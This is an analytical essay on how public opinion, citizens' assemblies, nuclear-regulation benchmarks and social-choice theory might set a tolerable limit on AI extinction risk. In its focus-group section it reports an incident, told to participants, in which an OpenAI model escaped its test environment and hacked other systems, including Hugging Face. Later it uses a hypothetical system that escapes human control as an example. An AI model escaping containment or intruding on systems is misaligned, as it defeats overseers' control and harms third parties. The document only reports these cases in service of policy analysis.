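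The people who knew least about the topic changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. A pollster might have counted them as informed afterwards, but an equally able speaker who thought the danger was small might have moved their estimates the other way.

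The study measured people's beliefs about the risk, not their tolerance for it. Someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may have thought all along that a 1% risk was too much. To find out whether the event also changed people's tolerance, the researchers would have had to ask participants before and after it what risk they would accept.

Campaigners' research into which messages move people shows how far informing people can differ from persuading them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which in each set was most compelling and which was least. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The study aimed to find out how to mobilise the public, and a person can care a great deal about extinction and still be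 more likely to sign a petition about their child's chatbot. The results therefore do not show how much extinction risk anyone would accept.

A true story can persuade people when a warning does not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the US research firm held in July and August. In the first round, the firm quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This horrified many participants and made catastrophic risks seem plausible to them.

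The incident is relevant evidence that most participants had not heard of, so in one sense learning about it made them better informed. But accurate information can still mislead when someone selects it for its effect, and Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. The story also reminded people of films such as *Terminator*.

Participants in the first round had supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For these policies, at least, a government would not have needed to change participants' estimates of the risk to win their support. But the report gives no sample sizes, and focus groups are a poor way to measure how common an opinion is.

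### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberation is a compromise between taking people's first answers and guessing what they would think if they knew more. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the poll again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and participants measurably learn about the subject. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet for longer and write their own recommendations.

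Because the participants correct themselves, real people hold the resulting preferences. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Their members could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when nobody has time to deliberate.

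Recent deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with more immediate issues than extinction. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two in late 2025. In one, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 Americans considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Another 273 formed a control group, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. In the other, *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve each action first. Asking them only for the maximum risk they would accept would not have revealed this condition.

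*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury in Brussels that considered whether to use AI to distribute electricity during shortages. *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (Peace Magazine, 2026) begins with data centres' use of energy and water, although the inquiry's name sounds closer to the question of extinction. The group's inquiry was also made up of people who signed themselves up.

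The fullest account is EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes four days of meetings in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted lottery. In the questionnaire, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's 20 proposals covered matters such as a federal AI office, support for workers and labels for human-made work. The assembly wanted limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of its proposals concerned extinction.

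The assembly's members reported viewing AI more favourably by the end, whereas the Harvard audience became more worried. The events differed in many ways, including the speakers. The main expert in Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, belonged to the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people can judge whether a speaker is fair and friendly more easily than they can tell whether the speaker has left something out.

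### Who writes the briefing?

Briefing a group on extinction risk is especially hard because experts' estimates differ so widely. A writer could lead with the double-digit estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), or with the forecasting panel's much lower figures. Both briefings would be accurate but would leave readers with very different impressions. Even if a briefing included every estimate, readers would still have to decide whom to believe.

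The Stanford forum on AI agents had Meta, Microsoft and other companies as partners, while academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing materials. This is better than letting the companies write the materials unchecked, but someone still has to choose the vetters. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They point out that a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits. The same could be said of the people who brief an assembly, but the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so an assembly could hardly do without their staff.

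Whoever convenes an assembly chooses its question, and a group asked to write rules for AI in schools will probably never discuss extinction. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank public processes by how much power they have. In the weakest, the authority in charge chooses the question and interprets the recommendations as it likes. In stronger ones, the result either binds the authority or takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding results are risky when participants are poorly informed. An assembly that set a binding limit on extinction risk would therefore need a far better briefing than one that only advised.

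Governments that are short of time may be tempted to use AI to consult the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore would prefer assemblies in every country but fears they would take too long, so she proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots. She acknowledges a serious problem: when The Economist compared 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries, the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and tended to flatten moral differences. A model that summarised millions of answers about extinction could shift the result towards its own values, and few people would notice.

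Even a perfect briefing would inform only the people who attend the assembly. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that requiring everyone else to accept an assembly's verdict makes them defer blindly to a few fellow citizens. The assembly's preference is again one that people who did not attend might have formed if briefed, but do not hold. This objection is weaker if the assembly only advises and publishes its reasons so that other people can make up their own minds.

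Organisers can avoid much of the dispute about the size of the risk by asking participants what they would accept if it were 0.1%, 1% or 5%. They could ask about each level both when a rival country would build the same system anyway and when a treaty would stop that country. Experts could then argue about which scenario is closest to the truth without reopening the question of values.

Organisers could also test how much the briefing matters by running two assemblies with members drawn from the same population. Researchers who consider the danger grave would write one briefing, and researchers who consider it small would write the other. If both assemblies set similar limits for each case, a government could be fairly confident that the limits came from the participants' values. If the limits differed widely, it would know that the briefings had strongly influenced them.

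## From individual tolerance to a limit for everyone

Welfare calculations treat a lottery that is certain to kill 1% of the world's people as exactly as bad as a 1% chance that everyone dies. In both cases, each person has a 1% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. If a survey asked people only how much danger they would accept for themselves, their answers would apply equally to both cases.

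Many people still think one of the two is clearly worse, but they disagree about which. Someone who dreads the end of humanity will prefer the lottery, because it leaves 99% of people alive. Someone else may prefer the shared risk, because it will probably kill nobody, while the lottery is sure to kill 80 million. The two cases differ in societal risk, which combines how likely a hazard is to kill many people at once with how many it would kill. To set a limit for everyone, a government has to decide whether societal risk matters apart from the risk to each individual, and then how to combine people's differing answers.

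### Sharing risk fairly and avoiding catastrophe

Avoiding catastrophes can conflict with fairness. Suppose a danger threatens Ann and Bob, and a government can either let it kill Ann for certain or spread it so that each of them faces an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Spreading the danger is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both die.

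In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that this conflict is general. Someone who prefers to share risks equally and judges results only by the number of deaths must also prefer an uncertain number of deaths to a certain number equal to its average. That person should choose the 1% chance of extinction over the lottery.

Keeney assumed that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. If a single coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die, each has a 50% chance of death, so the risk is shared as fairly as with two separate tosses. But the chance that both die rises from 25% to 50%. Someone who cares about fairness for its own sake can therefore prefer the separate tosses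 without sacrificing any fairness. Similarly, if eight billion people each faced a separate 1% risk, very close to 80 million would die, whereas a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe could mean a 1% chance that everyone dies.

Evidence on whether people are averse to catastrophe is mixed. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with a separate 1-in-*N* risk for each person. Most people's answers favored the one certain death, which counts here as catastrophe aversion. But the separate risks would rarely kill more than two or three people, so this is weak evidence about attitudes to extinction. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of many kinds of social risk and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

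The economist Marc Fleurbaey thinks a risk that everyone shares equally should get no special treatment. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he argues that if people would be as well off as each other in every possible outcome, the population is like one person taking a risk. In his view, a government that refuses such a risk when everyone would take it is being paternalistic.

Fleurbaey judges policies by their outcomes (ex post) as well as by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante). He imagines a change in the climate that will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Nobody's prospects need look worse, because each person might gain, but the distribution of wellbeing is certain to end up much worse. To account for this, he finds, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the actual, unequal distribution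 if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighted by probability.

Suppose survivors have a wellbeing of 1 and the dead have 0. One way to penalise inequality is to average the square roots of people's wellbeing and then square the result. The lottery scores 0.99², or about 0.98. The 1% extinction risk scores 0.99, with no penalty for inequality, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. By this measure, the lottery is about as bad as a 2% risk of extinction.

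Fleurbaey accepts that people may want to put avoiding catastrophe above all else when a disaster for one generation threatens the existence of the next, as extinction would. His model has a fixed population, which can include future people, but it can't easily handle a risk that determines who will ever exist. His argument is therefore a good reason to treat extinction risk like any other shared risk if only living people count, but a much weaker reason if future people count too.

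### What nuclear regulators limit

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets separate standards for individual and societal risk. In the 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the boundaries of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year apply to one member of the public's risk of death, however many others face the same risk. For a worker, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. ONR also uses the first two figures to judge the risk that radiation accidents at a site pose to any one person, on or off the site.

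For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, counting all such accidents at a site together.

None of these figures is a legal limit. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) traces its accident standards to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements, so the public may have influenced them without being polled. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues explain that operators must typically do so until the cost of a further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A plant above the upper boundary may even keep running temporarily if the operator cannot practicably make it safer at once but has a clear plan to do so later. If a government borrowed the 1 in 10,000 figure for AI without the duty to keep reducing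 risk, a developer could stop improving safety as soon as it met the limit.

ONR also warns inspectors against justifying a short period of high risk by averaging it over a longer one. Averaging the danger from AI over a century could hide a few very risky years in the same way.

The figures may soon change. ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework once it has the findings of a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk. The government presented the panel, in a statement on the UK Parliament website, as part of an effort to "restore proportionality in decision-making".

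### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

Many regulators express societal risk as a curve on a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents up the side. The curve slopes downwards, so that larger accidents have to be rarer. ONR's standard gives only one point, at 100 deaths, so anyone who wants to extend it has to choose a slope. If *N* is the number of deaths, the highest tolerable yearly frequency could be

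*F* = 10⁻⁵ × (100/*N*)^*a*

With *a* = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays at 0.001 deaths a year. With *a* = 2, that accident has to be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a strong aversion to catastrophe. Eight billion deaths is 80 million times as many as 100.

| Standard | Highest yearly extinction risk |
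|---|---|
| Individual risk, upper boundary for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk, lower boundary | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 or more deaths, upper level, without extending it | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same level, extended with *a* = 1 | 1 in 8 trillion |
| The same level, extended with *a* = 2 | 1 in 640 billion billion |

The extended figures are too speculative to use as limits. The choice of slope alone changes the limit by a factor of 80 million, and experience with industrial accidents can't show which slope is right for extinction. Nobody could check whether an AI system met a limit of 1 in 8 trillion, because the risk estimate would be far more likely than that to be wrong. For comparison, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once every 100 million years.

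The extension also ignores how many people benefit. ONR's standard applies to one nuclear site, whereas advanced AI might benefit the whole world. If we divided the world into 8,000 regions of a million people and allowed each region the same 0.001 expected deaths a year, the total would be eight, which corresponds to an annual extinction risk of 1 in a billion. This limit is 8,000 times looser than the one from treating the world as one site, and it is hard to say which comparison is better.

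Someone who agrees with Parfit might want a curve that drops sharply at the point where nobody is left to rebuild.

The individual standard applies directly to extinction, because extinction would kill every individual. By this standard, an extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever one thinks about catastrophes. A risk at that level would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction over a century. A supporter of AI could reply that AI might cure people's cancers, while a nuclear plant gives its neighbours no such benefit. That is a fair reason to consider a looser limit for AI, but not to ignore the comparison.

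### Pay for dangerous work

Economists who use welfare to calculate an acceptable risk mostly start from what people accept in return for small personal dangers, such as the extra pay roofers get. This could be a poor guide to a shared risk, because people choose their jobs. Those who mind danger least take the dangerous ones, so the extra pay reflects their preferences more than other people's.

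Suppose five people would want at least $200, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. A firm that needs two roofers can hire the first two for $500 each, and an economist would infer from their pay that the value of a statistical life is $5 million. But if all five had to bear the same risk, they would want at least $5,340 each on average, which implies a value of about $53 million. Extinction risk falls on everyone, so the roofers' pay would understate how much the whole group minds that risk.

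A survey that asked everyone about small risks to themselves would avoid this problem, but it would still cover only each person's own death. Jones answers this in his slides, where he writes that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that it is "Just total risk that matters". Suppose someone has a 5% chance of dying of cancer, and AI would remove that danger while adding a 3% risk of extinction. Their chance of dying from one or the other would fall from 5% to 3%, so they should accept the AI if they care only about staying alive.

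Jones has a good reply to anyone who thinks that dying with everyone else is worse for the person who dies. Fleurbaey's argument about equal risks supports it too. But many people also care about what happens after they die, which is why parents buy life insurance that would be worthless if everyone died with them. Jones's reply therefore covers only the part of a person's tolerance that concerns their own survival.

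### Five tolerances and one limit

Even if everyone agreed to judge extinction risk like any other danger, they would still tolerate different amounts of it. Suppose the highest extinction risks that five people would accept for the same benefit are 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The limit for everyone depends on the aggregation rule, the method used to combine their answers into one figure.

| Aggregation rule | Limit | People exposed to more risk than they accept |
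|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0% | 0 |
| Four of the five must accept | 0.01% | 1 |
| Median | 0.1% | 2 |
| Mean | About 2.2% | 4 |

A veto respects the claim that nobody may put another person at serious risk without their consent. Always choosing what is best for whoever benefits least also leads to a veto. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) describes this rule as a dictatorship of the most risk-averse person. Under a veto, adding more people to the survey can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged, and in a large sample the limit will almost certainly be zero.

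The median is the highest risk that would pass a majority vote. Three of the five would accept a project with a 0.1% risk, but at most two would accept anything riskier. Using the median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If the boldest person said 100% instead of 10%, the median would stay at 0.1%, while the mean would rise to about 20%.

The median is also easier to measure. Half of SARA's respondents refused a 1% risk, which roughly locates the median but leaves the mean almost unknown. If those who refused would accept no risk and the rest would accept exactly 1%, the mean would be 0.5%. If those who refused would accept almost 1% and the rest would accept any risk up to 100%, the mean would be about 50%.

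The median's weakness is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Two people lose the vote whether they are mildly uneasy or horrified. The mean gives more weight to the size of each answer, and its supporters can argue that someone with a lot to gain should count for more than someone who barely cares. But a high tolerance doesn't always mean a lot to gain. The person who said 10% might desperately need a new medicine, or might care less than the others about dying. The mean treats both cases alike, and in this example it exposes four of the five people to more risk than they accept.

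### Adding up welfare

A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 gives some support to adding up people's interests, though not to averaging their stated tolerances. Suppose that each person chooses between risky options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the government does the same with its own values, and everyone uses the same probabilities. Finally, suppose that whenever every individual is indifferent between two options, the government is indifferent too. The government's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

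*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is its weight. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways.

The theorem does not determine the weights, and they can matter more than the survey answers. A stated tolerance shows only how large a person's gain from AI is compared with their own loss from extinction, so it can't show whether one person's gain is larger than another's.

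Suppose first that all five people would lose equally from extinction and differ only in how much they gain from AI. The person who accepts a 10% risk must expect a gain worth about 11% of what they would lose by dying, while the person who accepts no risk expects no gain. If we add up all five people's gains and losses, the highest risk worth taking is about 2.4%, close to the mean.

Now suppose all five would gain equally but differ in how bad they think extinction would be. For the person who accepts a 10% risk, extinction is nine times as bad as the gain is good. For the person who accepts 0.01%, it is 9,999 times as bad, and for the person who accepts no risk, it is infinitely bad, so the limit is zero. If the most cautious person would accept a risk of one in a million instead, the limit would be about 1 in 200,000, and that one person would account for 99% of the total loss. Nozick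 called someone whose utility dominates the sum in this way a "utility monster".

The same five answers can therefore justify a limit of 2.4% or of zero, even though both calculations count everyone equally. Asking people for their reasons would narrow the gap, but someone would still have to judge how one person's dread of extinction compares with another's hope of a cure.

The theorem also leaves little room for objections to inequality. Fleurbaey explains that anyone who wants to give extra weight to equality must give up one of the theorem's assumptions, and either stop judging policies by their expected value to society or sometimes override what every individual would prefer.

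### When people agree for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem requires people to agree on probabilities, and they don't agree on them for AI. Carla and David disagreed about a launch partly because they had different beliefs. Different beliefs can also be the only reason people agree on a decision.

Suppose Ines tolerates an extinction risk of up to 1% and believes that a new system carries a risk of 0.1%. Omar tolerates up to 20% and believes the risk is 10%. Both say that the company should launch it. If new evidence convinces them both that the risk is 5%, Ines will oppose the launch and Omar will still support it. So their earlier agreement gave the company no good reason to think that the launch was acceptable to both.

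The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In a 2004 paper, Itzhak Gilboa, David Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. The men can't both be right, so a bystander has little reason to respect their agreement.

Spurious unanimity can affect the choice of a rule as well as a policy. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group deciding whether to require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone backs the rule, expecting to get the result they want.

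A limit on extinction risk could win public support in the same way. Suppose half the population wants AI development to continue and believes the risk is 0.1%, while the other half wants it to stop and believes the risk is 10%. Both halves would vote for a 1% limit, the first because they expect it to allow development and the second because they expect it to end development. A poll would show unanimous support, but half the population would be dismayed once regulators published an estimate of the risk.

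As a remedy, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose respecting unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. With this restriction, society's utility is again a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of their beliefs. Pollsters can partly follow this advice by stating the risk in the question, as long as respondents believe the figure.

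Even agreement on a probability can mislead. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a horse race to illustrate this problem, called complementary ignorance, which could also arise with AI. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: a system is safe, it will help terrorists build a deadly weapon, or it will escape human control. One expert has ruled out the weapon and another has ruled out the escape, but neither knows what the other has found, so both put the risk at 50%. If they shared their evidence, they would know that the system was safe. Experts could also agree on a low figure while holding separate evidence that together pointed to a disaster, so a government should ask for their reasons before relying on their agreement.

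### Whose estimate should the government use?

One compromise is to average the two beliefs, which can be done in more than one way. The ordinary average of Ines's 0.1% and Omar's 10% is about 5%, which Ines would refuse. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 1%, roughly the most she would accept. The choice of method could therefore decide whether the launch goes ahead, even though neither person has changed their mind.

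A government could avoid averaging beliefs by approving a policy only if it is better under every plausible belief. This protects people if the optimists are wrong, but it gives the most pessimistic credible expert something like a veto over the launch. If the same test applied to a ban, the most optimistic expert could block that too, and the government could approve neither.

Danan and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, let people hold a range of beliefs instead of a single estimate, and count a person's preference only if it holds across their whole range. Suppose Ines admits that the risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, and Omar thinks it is between 1% and 15%. Omar still clearly favours the launch, but Ines no longer does, because by her own standards launching would be a mistake if the risk were above 1%. Asking for a range removes the spurious unanimity without changing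 either person's tolerance. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) goes further in keeping disagreement visible, by requiring society to consider every combination of the beliefs that its members find plausible.

The economist Florian Mudekereza's *Robust Social Planning* (2025) opens with experts who disagree about whether AI will help humanity or cause its extinction. It models a government that worries that everyone's beliefs may be wrong. The government tests each policy against an imaginary opponent, who picks the probabilities that would do the most harm but faces a penalty for straying far from beliefs the government finds plausible. Mudekereza proves that, under his conditions, this government always adopts a single person's belief rather than combining several people's.

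Part of the reason is that a cautious government judges each policy by the worst forecast it considers. Adding a mixture of two forecasts doesn't change that judgment, because the mixture is never worse than the more pessimistic of the two. Mudekereza also finds that when the government must use all the beliefs that people have in common, the weight on each person's forecast varies with the policy under review. This makes comparisons between policies less reliable, because the forecast can change from one policy to the next.

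The result is less alarming for AI policy than it sounds, because it depends on how the government chooses among beliefs. In the 2025 version of the paper, the government adopts the belief under which its best available policy has the highest expected welfare. In the case of Ines and Omar, it would adopt Ines's estimate of 0.1%, because the launch looks most attractive if the risk is low. Few people would call that choice cautious. The theorem is still a useful warning that the desire for caution can conflict with the desire to include everyone's beliefs.

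In a revised version, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* (2026), Mudekereza again finds that the problem can be avoided if people want different things but share some beliefs. Ines and Omar want different things, and they now share some beliefs because their ranges overlap between 1% and 2%. If a government used only this overlap, the launch would be acceptable to Omar and, except at the very bottom of the overlap, unacceptable to Ines. The government would then need an aggregation rule to decide between them.
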